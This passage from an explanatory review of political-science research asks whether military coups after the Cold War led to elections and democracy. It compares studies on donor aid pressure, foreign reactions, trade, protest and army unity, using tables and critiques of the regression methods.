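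The 2011 draft also found that during the Cold War, the odds of an election in a given year after a military coup were only about a fifth of those after other coups. After 1991 the gap was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Officers may have become more willing to leave power, or the later sample may have been too small to show a difference.

### Did dependence on aid deter coups?

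If plotters expect donors to insist on elections, countries that depend on aid should have fewer coups. As an illustration, Goemans and Marinov's 2011 draft includes a simple regression, which shows no sign that aid deterred coups after 1991. The estimated effect of 0.92 is slightly toward more coups, but the standard error of 1.88 is too large to tell whether aid made coups more or less likely.

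Democracy made a clearer difference. After 1991, the odds of a coup in an electoral democracy were about a sixth of those in other countries, after allowing for income, growth and past coups. Before 1991, the odds were almost the same. This fits the formal model quite well, since donors should be best at deterring coups against newly elected governments. But the same pattern would appear if democracies had become more popular or better at controlling their armies.

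Goemans also reports a structural break in the number of coups after 1992, a shift too abrupt to look like random variation around a steady rate. The date is close to the one the theory predicts, but a break in the worldwide total can't show that aid-dependent countries caused it.

### The years the regression leaves out

The raw comparison continues to 2006, but the aid regressions in both drafts stop at 2001. Goemans and Marinov chose that year because they expected the attacks of 11 September 2001 to change what the United States asked of other governments, and because they wanted to avoid the effects of China's growing presence in poor countries. Their data were also sparser by 2004.

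Stopping there makes sense for a test of the theory, because it limits the sample to the years when Western donors had the fewest competitors and distractions. But the estimate covers only that one decade, which was unusually favourable for donors, so it doesn't show that aid had the same effect in 2005 or 2015.

The international climate seems to have changed by then. Hidaka (2019) collected the reasons soldiers gave for every successful coup between 1975 and 2014. Coup leaders began to cite democracy after the Cold War but had largely stopped by the second half of the 2000s. Hidaka connects this to the rise and fall of international opposition to coups. Public justifications are a poor guide to motives, but they show what coup leaders thought foreign governments wanted to hear.

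Independent re-runs of the aid regression are hard to find, although the journal's page for *Coups and Democracy* provides the data and two online appendices. The most useful checks would be to measure aid before each coup, drop the spells that began during the Cold War, and remove one country at a time to see whether the result depends on any single country.

### Who left office

An election matters less if the man who led the coup is still in charge afterwards. According to *Coups and Democracy*, coup leaders were out of power after 76 per cent of post-Cold War elections. The 2011 draft gives the same figure, based on 29 elections, so about 22 coup leaders were out of power and 7 remained. In the 2008 draft, which covers 49 elections, the share is 65 per cent.

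Coup leaders didn't necessarily lose these elections. Some had already handed power to another officer or a caretaker, and others never stood. When Goemans and Marinov instead asked whether the vote replaced whoever was then in office, the share fell to 51 per cent of 33 elections. Neither measure detects a coup leader who leaves office but gets an ally elected.

The improvement after 1991 came from holding elections more often, not from elections becoming better at removing coup leaders. During the Cold War, 78 per cent of coup leaders were out of power after the vote, and the vote replaced 62 per cent of incumbents. The later elections were still real contests. Incumbents lost office in only about a third of all 1,881 elections in the data used for the 2008 draft, whether or not a coup had come first, and observers judged 82 per cent of the post-coup elections they monitored after the Cold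 War to be free of serious fraud.

The 2008 draft also measured the change in political freedom around each election, using the Polity index, which rates countries on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Scores rose by an average of 3.7 points during the Cold War and 2.0 points after it. Goemans and Marinov estimate that about half of post-coup elections amounted to a transition to democracy. A 2016 article on Oxford University Press's blog reports a smaller average rise since 1991, less than one point over the five years after a coup. That average covers all countries that had coups, including those that never held an election.

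## Whether the elections led to democracy

In May 2014, less than a year after Egypt's army overthrew an elected president, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi won a presidential election with 97 per cent of the vote. According to the politics site Good Authority, none of the major opposition parties took part. Such a vote can still count as a competitive election, but it did not make Egypt a democracy, because voters had no real chance of removing the government.

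Several researchers have therefore looked at how a country is governed some years after a coup, rather than whether it held an election. They find a smaller improvement since the Cold War than Marinov and Goemans did, and they disagree about whether coups make democracy more likely at all.

### Do coups push dictatorships into democracy?

Thyne and Powell's *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy* (2016) reports the most hopeful results. It covers only authoritarian countries, where most coups take place, from 1950 to 2008. For each year, Thyne and Powell recorded whether a country had recently had a coup or a failed attempt. They then checked whether its score on the Polity index, which runs from −10 to 10, rose to 6 or higher, their threshold for democracy.

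Countries with a recent coup or coup attempt were more likely to become democracies, especially if they had been very autocratic or had a long-serving ruler. Thyne and Powell argue that a successful coup leader needs legitimacy and economic growth, and can get both faster by democratising. They also argue that a ruler who survives a failed coup sees that he must reform to stay in power.

The effect may be small. *Are coups good for democracy* (2016), by Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, repeated the test with the same method and found that a coup after the Cold War raised the probability of democracy by only 1.2 per cent. If that means 1.2 percentage points in each of the three years the test treats as recent, a coup adds less than four points in total. The link also disappeared once the paper accounted for whether soldiers already ran the country. Military governments have more coups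 than other dictatorships and are also more likely to give way to democracy, so a test that ignores this can overstate the effect of coups.

The evidence for the argument about failed coups is weaker. Derpanopoulos and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of failed coups led to democracy and 3 per cent to a new dictatorship, while the rest left the existing regime in place.

A test that counts only countries crossing the threshold for democracy also misses most of what coups do. A junta that lowers a country's Polity score from −2 to −7, or improves it from −7 to −2, does not affect the result. *Good coup, bad coup*, a 2015 Predictive Heuristics blog post by the political scientist Andreas Beger, counts movement in both directions. It groups Polity scores into broad categories and compares each country's category a week before a successful coup with its category two years later. Of 227 coups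 since 1950, 18 per cent left the country more democratic, 40 per cent left it less so, and 41 per cent made no difference.

Those figures make coups against dictators look worse than they were, because they also include coups against democracies, which had more freedom to lose. Most of the 227 coups also took place during the Cold War. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1990, more than a third of coups were followed by a freer government.

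Dahl and Gleditsch find that coups make countries more likely to move toward either democracy or autocracy, and that the direction depends a lot on protest. Mass protest has almost twice the effect on the chance of democratic reform when there is also a coup. Without protest, successful coups tend to make a country more autocratic. The average effect across all coups can therefore be near zero even if individual coups change a great deal.

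### What replaced the dictators

Derpanopoulos and colleagues also left out coups against democracies, but for a different reason. Democracies that fall to a coup often recover quickly, and it would be odd to credit the coup with restoring the democracy it had ended. A coup against a dictatorship can have three outcomes. The country can become a democracy, which here means that power changes hands through a free and fair election. A new group can set up its own dictatorship, as happened under Idi Amin in Uganda in 1971. Or the same group can stay in charge under a new leader, as in Nigeria in 1975, when one general replaced another.

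| Result of a successful coup against a dictatorship | 1950–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy within two years | 14% | 40% |
| New dictatorship | 56% | 50% |
| Same regime, new leader | 32% | 10% |

The first column adds up to slightly more than 100 because the figures come from separate calculations. The share of coups that led to democracy nearly tripled, about the same proportional rise as Marinov and Goemans found for elections. But a new dictatorship remained the most common result, and its share hardly fell. Almost all the gain in democracy was matched by a drop in the share of coups that only changed the leader.

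The later column is based on very few coups. A separate part of the study, on civilian deaths before and after coups, lists only 19 successful coups against dictatorships from 1990 to 2014. With about 20 coups, a result of 40 per cent is compatible with an underlying rate of 22 to 61 per cent, which is still above the Cold War's 14 per cent. It is much less certain whether democracy or a new dictatorship was the more common outcome. Of the 19 coups listed, seven led to democracy, seven led to a new dictatorship and five changed only the leader.

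Judging by yearly human rights scores, repression rose after coups that set up new dictatorships, and it rose more after the Cold War than during it. Repression fell after coups that led to democracy, but only in the later period. The monthly death counts are too sparse to confirm this pattern. In most categories the typical change was zero, and the seven democratising coups had no recorded killings by the state either before or after.

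Guinea shows why classification is difficult, since two different descriptions of its 2008 coup are both accurate by their own definitions. Captain Moussa Dadis Camara took power that December, a day after the long-time dictator Lansana Conté died, and many Guineans welcomed him. In September 2009 his security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest. Guinea nevertheless held a multiparty presidential election in 2010. Some scholars have listed the coup among those that led to competitive elections, while Derpanopoulos and colleagues record the junta as a dictatorship that did not give way to democracy.

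### Fixed effects and the missing juntas

The percentages above can't show whether the coups caused the change, because a dictatorship that suffers a coup may already be close to collapse. To address this, Derpanopoulos and colleagues used a regression with "fixed effects" for each of 285 dictatorships, which gives each one its own baseline chance of becoming a democracy. They could then test whether a dictatorship was more likely to become a democracy in years with a recent coup than in its other years. Anything constant throughout a regime's life, such as its colonial history or how it seized power, can't distort the result.

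On this test, coups after the Cold War had a positive but statistically insignificant link with democracy. The link with new dictatorships was clear. A recent coup raised the chance that one dictatorship would replace another by 19 percentage points during the Cold War and 27 points afterwards. Some link with new dictatorships is to be expected, because coups aim to replace the people in power.

The method has a serious weakness when regimes are short. If a dictatorship lasts 30 years and has one coup in the middle that changes only the leader, the regression can compare the three years around the coup with the other 27. But the junta that seized power in Niger in February 2010 and left after the elections of early 2011 had a recent coup behind it the whole time. With no coup-free years for comparison, the junta drops out of the estimate, along with the democracy that followed.

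In *Reanalysis: Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016), the political scientist Michael Miller argued that fixed effects for each regime remove most of the recent coups from the sample. With fixed effects for each country instead, the years after Niger's 2010 coup can be compared with other years of Nigerien dictatorship. With that change, coups after 1989 are associated with a higher chance of democracy.

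Derpanopoulos and colleagues replied in 2017 that they had already published the same result in their appendix. They also defended their main method, arguing that using a separate baseline for each country means assuming that all its dictatorships were equally prone to coups and equally likely to democratise, which is doubtful where a military junta followed a civilian strongman. But they agreed that their method effectively drops the short-lived regimes, and they listed 16 of them, half of which became democracies.

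Four of those eight don't support the case for coups. The juntas in Sierra Leone in 1997, Mali in 2012 and Thailand in 1991 and 2006 had overthrown democracies, so their departure restored democracy. The other four are Haiti in 1988, Guinea-Bissau in 2003, Egypt in 2011 and Niger in 2010. According to the reply, the difference between the two methods depends on whether these four count.

With only four cases that led to democracy, the result is sensitive to individual judgements. The list records Mauritania's junta of 2005 to 2007 as not having led to democracy, although it held elections that brought in a civilian government. Counting it would raise the total to five. The result also depends on how the data divide up regimes. Egypt's military council of 2011–12 is listed as a separate dictatorship, so Hosni Mubarak's fall counts as one dictatorship replacing another, and the 2012 election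 belongs to a regime that the main test leaves out.

The country version seems better for judging whether juntas now leave sooner. If donor pressure works, juntas should hand over power within a year or two, and a method that discards juntas that do so can't detect the effect. Even so, the four democracies did not all last. Soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991 and Egypt's in 2013, each within about a year of his taking office. Guinea-Bissau had another successful coup in 2012, and Niger had one in 2023.

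Miller's later work gives more support to the idea that coups can open the way to democracy. *Research Interests*, his web page summarising his own publications, describes his 2021 book on 139 transitions to democracy since 1800. More than nine in ten either followed a violent shock, such as a coup, civil war or defeat in war, or came about when a ruling party introduced democracy and later won power under it. This is compatible with the finding that most coups against dictators fail to bring democracy, because there have been so many coups that even a small share of them could have led to many democracies.

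### Five years later

The political scientist Oisín Tansey followed countries for longer in *The Limits of the "Democratic Coup" Thesis* (2016). For each of 34 coups between 1991 and 2009, he recorded the country's Freedom House rating five years later. Freedom House is an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties.

| Freedom House rating five years after the coup | Coups | Share |
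|---|---|---|
| Free | 2 | 6% |
| Partly Free | 20 | 59% |
| Not Free | 12 | 35% |

The countries' Polity scores rose by only 0.8 points on average, but large gains and losses can cancel out in an average. If one country gained eight points and another lost six, the average rise would be one point.

The studies used different tests, so two Free countries out of 34 can be consistent with a 40 per cent rate of democracy. Freedom House's top rating also covers civil liberties such as a free press and independent courts, so a country can choose its leaders in a fair election and still be only Partly Free. Tansey also included coups against elected governments, and he checked after five years instead of two, which gave new democracies more time to fail.

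In nine countries, another coup followed the election that was supposed to end the first one. In Mauritania, for example, the civilian government that took office after the 2007 election lasted until August 2008, when the army removed it. In his summary for Oxford University Press's blog, Tansey accepts that coup leaders face a harder international environment than before 1991, but warns against treating this as good news for democracy. He writes that coups bring instability and repression more often than not.

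A rating from five years after a coup doesn't show how much the coup changed the country. A country rated Partly Free at that point has improved if it was Not Free before the coup and has got worse if it was Free, but both cases count toward the same total. Tansey's ratings are good evidence that few coup countries became full democracies, but weaker evidence that the coups left these countries worse off.

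Tansey's table also lists the post-coup votes in the Gambia in 1996 and Cambodia in 1998 as fair. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh seized power in 1994, banned the main parties of the old government, and then won the presidency. In Cambodia, Hun Sen ousted his co-prime minister by force and won the election a year later. In *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies*, Elischer names both countries among those where coup leaders used multiparty elections to build a lasting authoritarian regime.

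A measure that counts both votes as fair is probably based on whether observers reported serious fraud in the voting or the count. If so, it would miss what a government did months earlier to choose or frighten its opponents. The same problem may affect Goemans and Marinov's finding that most monitored post-coup elections were free of serious fraud. It doesn't affect Tansey's main figures, because they use Freedom House and Polity ratings, which cover the whole political system.

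Polity scores are also an incomplete measure of democracy. Elischer, who was examining 25 African coups since 1990 case by case, wrote in a comment on the Predictive Heuristics post that the results so far seemed much more negative than the scores suggested.

### Why elections could speed up without much more democracy

The studies conflict less than their titles imply. Goemans and Marinov's 2008 draft estimated that about half of post-coup elections amounted to a transition to democracy. Halving the election rates of 27 per cent during the Cold War and 72 per cent afterwards gives 13.5 and 36 per cent, close to the 14 and 40 per cent rates of democracy that Derpanopoulos and colleagues found. The close match is partly luck, because the first study allows five years and covers all coups, while the second allows two years and covers only coups against dictators. But it suggests that a post-coup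 election was about as likely to bring democracy after 1991 as before, and that democracy followed coups more often mainly because more elections were held.

The studies also make different comparisons. Marinov and Goemans ask whether coup leaders held elections sooner after 1991 than before. The fixed-effects test estimates whether a coup made a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy. Dictatorships of all kinds came under more pressure to open up in the 1990s. If those without coups also democratised more often, coups may have added little to a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy, even if coup leaders held elections much sooner than before.

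Part of the rise in elections may come from a change in which kinds of government fell. From 1950 to 1989, 49 per cent of dictatorships and 35 per cent of democracies had at least one coup. Since 1990 the figure has been 12 per cent for both. Democracies tend to recover quickly, so if more of the coups were against democracies, elections would become more common even if nothing changed after coups against dictatorships. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rise from 14 to 40 per cent covers only coups against dictators.

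Coup leaders also had reason to give donors what they asked for and no more. Donors can easily see whether a government has held a multiparty election, but they have a much harder time judging whether the courts are independent or whether officials pressured rural voters. A leader who wants his aid back can therefore hold an election while still controlling the courts and pressuring voters.

Miller found this pattern among dictatorships in general. In a 2020 study of autocracies without multiparty elections between 1946 and 2010, he predicted which would become democracies and which would adopt elections but remain authoritarian. Countries that depended on democracies for trade or military alliances were more likely to adopt elections without becoming democracies. This dependence did not help predict democracy, whose main predictor was the weakness of the regime. The study doesn't measure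 aid and isn't limited to coup governments, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

In his results, controlled elections were more common where incomes were low and inequality was high, because poorer voters are easier to manage. In an earlier study of 167 countries, he found that economic development made democracy more likely only where a ruler had recently been violently overthrown. Together, these findings imply that coups offer a better opening for democracy in fairly well-off countries than in poor ones. But donors have the most influence in the poorest countries, so they may be best able to secure elections where elections are least likely to lead to democracy.

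### Elections that kept soldiers in power

Political scientists call a government an electoral autocracy if it holds multiparty elections but controls them well enough to avoid losing. Elischer lists 11 such regimes that began with a coup after 1990: Algeria (1992), Nigeria (1993), the Gambia (1994), Cambodia (1997), the Comoros (1999), Pakistan (1999), Fiji (2006), Mauritania (2008), Egypt (2013), Thailand (2014) and Zimbabwe (2017). By his account, the military lost its political influence only in the Gambia.

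The list includes only coups that ended this way, so we can't use it to estimate how often coups do. Some entries are also open to dispute. Nigeria's ruling party lost the 2015 presidential election and gave up power, which ruling parties in electoral autocracies aren't expected to do. Elischer would reply that senior officers had switched their support to the winning side, so the army remained influential whichever party governed. His remark that Fiji's coup leader showed little sign of leaving is now out of date, since Frank Bainimarama lost office after the December 2022 election.

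A junta can tilt an election without stuffing ballot boxes, and observers who watch only the polling stations may see little of it. In Thailand, the officers who took over in 2014 had their own appointees write a new constitution, which came into force in 2017 and strengthened institutions historically close to the army. They formed a party, Palang Pracharath, to fight the 2019 election. After the vote, a military-appointed electoral commission changed the formula for allocating some seats, which helped the junta's party at the expense of the others.

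Algeria's rulers also relied on the constitution. A 1996 amendment gave the president extensive powers over the legislature, so losing a parliamentary election would have weakened them less. In Egypt, the security forces used violence against politicians who opposed Sisi.

Zimbabwe had several of the conditions that are supposed to favour democracy. When Robert Mugabe at first refused to resign in November 2017, the army encouraged crowds to march against him, as Dahl and Gleditsch describe. His successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, quickly promised "free and fair" elections within four to five months, according to The Monkey Cage's *It's been one year since Zimbabwe toppled Mugabe* (2018). He held elections in July 2018 and won, and Mugabe's old party, ZANU-PF, stayed in government. The protesters and the army had both wanted Mugabe gone, but once he was out, the crowds had much less influence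 over the officers than Portugal's crowds had in 1974.

Even a controlled election can benefit the people who vote in it. Miller found that autocracies with multiparty elections have better health, education, gender equality and basic freedoms than autocracies without them. For health and education, the benefit was as large as democracy's. He also found that countries with a longer history of contested elections were more likely to become democracies later, and to stay democratic. These results cover all kinds of autocracies, and he did not test governments that came from coups separately.

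The Gambia took that slower route. Jammeh used the 1996 election to turn himself from a coup leader into a civilian president, and he won the next three elections. He lost in 2016 and refused to accept the result, but left the country in January 2017 as West African troops moved in.

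## Tests of outside pressure against other explanations

Aid dependence is only a proxy for donor pressure, so the political scientist Clayton Thyne and colleagues tried to measure pressure more directly by recording how foreign governments and international organisations reacted to each coup. They found that these reactions strongly affect how long coup leaders stay in power. It is less clear that pressure produces elections, and other researchers have found that conditions inside the coup countries also predict what happens after a coup.

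### Foreign reactions and time in office

Thyne (2013), in *What Can Research on Coups Tell Us About Egypt?*, compared 205 leaders who took power in coups between 1951 and 2004. He sorted them by whether the reactions they drew in their first six months were mainly supportive or mainly negative. Leaders the international community supported lasted over two years longer than those it condemned. When he counted only the reactions of other states, the gap was over three years.

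Fewer than half of coup leaders last two years in office, so these differences are large. But part of the gap may arise because foreign governments have more reason to recognise a ruler who already looks secure. Rulers who fall within a few months also have less time to win support. A few leaders who stayed in power for decades could also raise the average for their group.

In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) used events data, which are dated records of who did what to whom, usually taken from news reports. They studied reactions inside the country as well as abroad, and expected hostile reactions to shorten a leader's rule. They concluded that international responses profoundly influenced how long leaders stayed in office, especially when those responses came from strong actors.

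Thyne and colleagues also found tentative evidence that the reactions of states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organisations mattered most afterwards. This doesn't fit well with the theory that outside pressure became effective only around 1991. It fits better with the idea that foreign support was always valuable, but the governments providing it changed what they asked for in return.

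Time in office is also a poor measure of whether outside pressure leads to elections. A leader weakened by foreign hostility may fall to another coup, which ends his rule early without an election.

### When condemnation backfires

Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, studied what kind of government follows a coup. They argue that support from democracies gives a coup leader a reason to hold elections, because he wants to keep that support and needs legitimacy at home. They also argue that a leader condemned by foreign governments is more likely to turn authoritarian to survive. They tested this using the reactions of states and international organisations, and concluded that outsiders play a key role in how democratic a government becomes after a coup.

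American politicians had the same disagreement over Egypt in 2013. Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham wanted to halt aid. Ed Royce and Eliot Engel, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the United States would lose its influence if it withdrew. President Obama avoided the word "coup", aid continued, and Egypt did not return to democracy. Thyne and Hitch point out that this one case can't settle who was right. A cut in aid might have pushed the generals back towards elections, pushed them further away, or made no difference.

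The donor theory is compatible with the idea that condemnation backfires if the penalty ends once the leader holds an election. In the worked example, donor pressure cut the value of staying in power from 0.7 to 0.3, below the 0.4 that an election was worth to the leader. If foreign governments kept punishing him after the vote, or he expected to go to prison, an election might be worth only 0.2 to him. He would then do better by staying in power, which is still worth 0.3 despite the donor pressure.

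A condemned leader can also try to regain favour without offering an election. Flinchum (2022), in *STAYING COMPLIANT OR STAYING IN OFFICE?*, found that coup governments tend to send more troops to peacekeeping missions than other governments, and that coup governments which drew negative signals sent more than those which did not. Peacekeeping may also help a ruler protect himself against another coup. If it earns him goodwill abroad as well, he has less need to offer an election.

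### The selection problem

Foreign governments choose which coups to react to, and their choices may depend on how likely an election already is. *The International Community's Reaction to Coups* (Shannon, Thyne and colleagues, 2015) counted the signals that states and international organisations sent to coup countries from 1950 to 2011. Coups against democracies and coups in wealthy countries drew more attention. States reacted when a coup threatened a democracy, while international organisations reacted to coups in Africa and to coups after the Cold War.

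Coups in countries with heavy trade or oil wealth did not reliably draw more reactions, which surprised Shannon and colleagues. They infer that governments and organisations care more about norms such as protecting democracy than about their material interests. That inference is stronger for words than for costly actions, because the study counts reactions, and a dozen critical statements may hurt a coup leader less than a single cut in aid.

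An invented example shows how selective reactions can mislead. Suppose there are 100 coups, half against elected governments and half against dictators, and foreign pressure has no effect. Elections follow 80 per cent of the coups against elected governments and 40 per cent of those against dictators. Foreign governments apply pressure after 40 of the coups against elected governments and 10 of those against dictators. Elections would then follow 36 of the 50 coups that drew pressure (72 per cent) and 24 of the other 50 (48 per cent). Pressure would seem to raise the chance of an election by 24 percentage points.

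A simple comparison could also make outside pressure look weaker than it is. Democracies often recover quickly after a coup, as the example assumes, but there is evidence that leaders who overthrow elected governments are less willing to hold elections. If so, foreign governments press hardest on the most stubborn leaders. A researcher can reduce the problem by comparing coups against similar governments in similarly rich countries, although diplomats may know things about a junta's plans that are not in any data set.

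A harder problem is that a junta may promise elections before it receives foreign support. When Western governments back such a junta, as they did in Guinea-Bissau in 2003, their support can appear in a regression to have caused democracy, even if the officers had decided to give up power before any foreign government responded. Tests of Thyne and Hitch's argument are especially prone to this error, because the argument predicts that support from democracies comes before elections.

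Selection also begins before the coup, because plotters who expect a harsh foreign response may never act. Powell and Ben Hammou write in *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral ‘Attaboys’* that would-be plotters think carefully about how foreign governments might respond and learn from recent cases. The coups that do happen will then more often be led by people who expected leniency or believed they could withstand pressure, so pressure will look less effective than it would be against an average plotter.

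Using the level of aid before a coup avoids some of these difficulties, because donors set it before they knew how the coup leader would behave. But donors may have given more to countries whose politics already looked promising, such as Benin during its 1990s reforms.

### Trade and investors

Goemans and Marinov expected domestic conditions to be poor predictors of when elections follow a coup. Chacha and Powell disagree, arguing that some coup leaders hand over power without a foreign government telling them to, because staying would damage the economy on which they and the army depend. A coup frightens investors and disrupts trade, and soldiers are badly equipped to run a complex economy. In Côte d'Ivoire, for example, average income fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000, after a coup in 1999.

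Their abstract refers to more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010, but the main tests cover at most 147 successful coups in dictatorships. They measure whether the country was a democracy in the third year afterwards, which was true in only 27 cases. Mauritania's 2005 coup counts as a failure on this measure because the army had overthrown the elected president by then, but Marinov and Goemans's study counts it as leading to an election.

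The next table shows the estimated chance of democracy after three years for countries at the 20th and 80th percentiles of each economic measure.

| Economic measure | 20th percentile | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of imports and exports | 9% | 45% |
| Willingness to keep money in banks | 12% | 29% |
| Range and sophistication of products | 9% | 43% |
| Use of life insurance contracts | 7% | Over 90% |

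The bank measure is a proxy for investors' confidence that the state will protect property and enforce contracts. Life insurance is a similar measure, since people buy it only if they trust a company to pay out years later. A fifth measure, private investment per person, had no statistically significant effect in the main tests.

The life insurance estimate is hard to believe. Only 21 of the 104 coups in that sample led to democracy. If the top fifth of the 104 coups each had a chance above 90 per cent of leading to democracy, they would account for about 19 of the 21, leaving two among the other 83.

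The trade result is more plausible, but the variable behind it may not measure dependence on trade. Chacha and Powell use the total value of a country's trade rather than its share of the economy, so a large country such as Brazil scores highly even if most of its businesses sell at home. They control for income per person but not for the size of the country. World trade also grew greatly between 1950 and 2010, so countries with later coups tend to score higher.

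Chacha and Powell find that their economic measures predict democracy better than the usual factors, such as income per person and the number of democracies nearby, but the improvement is modest. When comparing a random coup that led to democracy with a random one that didn't, the model without trade gives the first a higher chance of democracy about 70 per cent of the time. Adding trade raises this to about 74 per cent, while guessing would score 50.

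Their main tables don't include aid, so they can't show that trade matters more than donor pressure. They do include the Cold War, but the estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with the odds of democracy after Cold War coups being anywhere from about a seventh to nine times the odds after later coups. The number of nearby democracies rose at about the time the Cold War ended, which probably makes the two influences hard to separate.

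Aid may also matter in some countries and trade in others. Donors have the most influence over very poor governments, while worried investors and trading partners matter more to a country with a modern economy. Trade also creates outside pressure, because a country that exports a lot has more to lose from sanctions.

Generals don't always give up power when the economy suffers. Officers kept control in both Thailand and Egypt despite the economic damage that Chacha and Powell themselves describe. Factory output and consumer confidence fell in Thailand after the 2014 coup, and investors brought so many claims against Egypt that by mid-2015 it was the fourth most sued government in the world.

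### Protest

Dahl and Gleditsch attribute the differences between coups to the threat of protest. They count campaigns with more than 1,000 participants that demand regime change, and estimate how a country's Polity score changes afterwards. The effects halve every two years.

In countries that were not well-established democracies, a successful coup without such a campaign lowered the score by about 1 point in the first year. A campaign without a coup raised it by about 1.1 points. When a coup and a campaign occurred together, the score rose by about 1.7 points.

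That benefit largely disappears when the analysis includes all countries. The estimated first-year gain from a successful coup with mass protest falls to about 0.1 points, probably because the wider sample includes coups against elected governments. Protest can help soldiers remove not only a dictator but also an elected president, as happened in Egypt in 2013.

Koehler and Albrecht also reach a more pessimistic conclusion about dictatorships. In a 2021 article on coups during mass uprisings, they find that senior officers usually remove the leader to preserve the rest of the regime. They studied revolutionary situations, whereas Dahl and Gleditsch include failed coups and protests that took place years apart from the coup. It may therefore matter whether the crowds stay organised or go home once the army has removed the ruler.

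Even if protest explains why some coups turn out better than others, it doesn't explain the change in 1991. Dahl and Gleditsch find that protest had similar effects during and after the Cold War, and that coups had no general tendency to promote democracy in the later period. Protest could account for the rise in elections only if it accompanied coups much more often than before. Mass campaigns accompanied about 40 per cent of coup attempts in general. At that rate, they would have accompanied about 17 of the 43 successful coups from 1991 to 2006, but 31 of those coups led to elections.

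Leaving protest out of a study can also distort the estimated effect of foreign pressure. Johnson and Thyne argue that foreign governments are more lenient after coups that follow protests. If they are, and if these coups are also more likely to lead to elections, a study that omits protest will understate the effect of pressure after other coups.

### The need for legitimacy

Grewal and Kureshi's *How to sell a coup* (2019) treats elections as a way for coup leaders to justify the coup. A general who removes a dictator can say he acted to give people a vote, but one who removes an elected president has to explain why the last vote shouldn't count, and a new election might bring back the people he ousted. This would explain the paper's finding that coup leaders who oust elected presidents are less likely to hold elections.

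On its own, this explanation predicts the wrong trend. After the Cold War, a larger share of the world's governments were elected, so plotters had fewer dictators to overthrow, and elections after coups should have become rarer. The explanation fits the actual rise only if ideas about legitimacy changed at the same time, so that even officers who had overthrown elected governments felt they needed a vote.

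A change of that kind would be hard to separate from donor pressure, because coup leaders seek approval from foreign governments as well as from their own people. Grewal and Kureshi found an exception for leaders tied to American military aid, which suggests that foreign approval matters.

### Who carries out the coup

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, think that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed two kinds of coup. Using data on 477 coups and coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, they separate those led by elite officers, who already hold political power as defence ministers, chiefs of staff or junta members, from those led by combat officers, who are outside the political elite. Rank alone doesn't determine which group an officer belongs to. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser was an outsider when he led Egypt's 1952 coup, but he belonged to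 the junta by 1954, when he pushed aside General Naguib.

Insiders have more to lose from a new political system, so their coups should be less likely to lead to democracy. Albrecht and colleagues find that a coup or coup attempt by combat officers in the current year or the previous two raised a dictatorship's likelihood of becoming a democracy by about 105 per cent. Coups by elite officers, who are the insiders, had no statistically significant effect.

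The evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than this suggests. The coefficients are 0.80 for combat officers and 0.50 for elite officers, with standard errors of 0.33 and 0.37. The gap of 0.30 is smaller than either standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Coups by combat officers also made a new dictatorship about seven times as likely, so they did not reliably lead to democracy.

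Combat officers also succeeded in only 29 per cent of their coup attempts, compared with 76 per cent for elite officers. The main estimate therefore mostly reflects failed coups, after which the plotters could not call an election, although Albrecht and colleagues draw similar conclusions about successful coups.

The mix of plotters changed too little to explain much of the rise after 1991 in the share of coups followed by elections, from 27 to 72 per cent. Combat officers were responsible for about 60 per cent of all coups and attempts in the data, and 67 per cent of those since 2000. In the same analysis, a dictatorship's odds of becoming a democracy in a given year were about a third as high during the Cold War as afterwards, even after allowing for who carried out any recent coup.

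### Divisions within the army

A comparison of 12 attempts to return to civilian rule in Egypt, Mauritania, Niger, Fiji and Thailand challenges the donor theory most directly. Justin Hoyle and a fellow political scientist compared four possible influences: army unity, the strength of civil society, donor leverage and trade dependence. According to a 2023 summary in The Conversation, neither dependence on aid nor membership of an organisation with anti-coup rules discernibly influenced the juntas.

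Whether officers stayed in power after a coup depended most on the army's unity, which in turn depended on why they had acted. If they acted to defend the country's territory, public order or the army's own interests, most of the army backed them and they could stay. If they acted for other reasons, they either didn't seek power or met resistance from other soldiers and withdrew. Civil society groups also helped bring about withdrawal where they could rally people to demand civilian rule, as in Egypt after the 2011 coup.

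Niger depended on aid throughout the period of its 1996, 1999 and 2010 coups, but the last two juntas left power much sooner than the leader of the first coup. General dependence on aid can't explain that difference. Donors could still have influenced the officers by demanding more in 1999 or by strengthening those who already wanted to leave.

All 12 cases date from after the Cold War, so they can't show whether donors made coup leaders more likely to leave than before. The five countries also aren't a random sample, and an army's real motive is easier to identify once the outcome is known. The comparison supports the claim that aid dependence alone doesn't decide what a junta will do more strongly than the claim that donors have no influence.

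### Aid and democracy outside coup countries

Thad Dunning's *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) provides a check from outside the research on coups. Dunning reanalysed an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, in which aid had a small positive effect on democracy. He found this effect only in the post-Cold War years. In his view, recipients had little reason to believe donors' threats while donors were competing with the Soviet Union for allies.

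Dunning's result helps answer the objection that Marinov and Goemans's regression may reflect changes particular to Africa. A change that affected all African countries equally could not make aid matter more within Africa. But Dunning infers from the timing of the effect that donors' threats became credible, without measuring the threats. Donors may also have started giving more aid to countries that were already becoming democratic, which would produce much the same result.

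### How the explanations compare

A factor can explain which coup leaders hold elections without explaining why so many more of them did so after 1991. To explain the increase, it must also have changed or begun to matter around that time.

| Explanation | Prediction | Support | Could it explain the rise after 1991? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors tie aid to elections | Aid-dependent countries vote sooner, but only after the Cold War | Moderate. The regressions agree on the direction but are imprecise, and the comparison of 12 transitions found no effect of aid dependence | Yes, in part |
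| Foreign support and condemnation | Condemned leaders fall sooner, and support from democracies encourages elections | Fairly good for time in office, weaker for elections because of selection | Yes, if foreign governments changed their demands |
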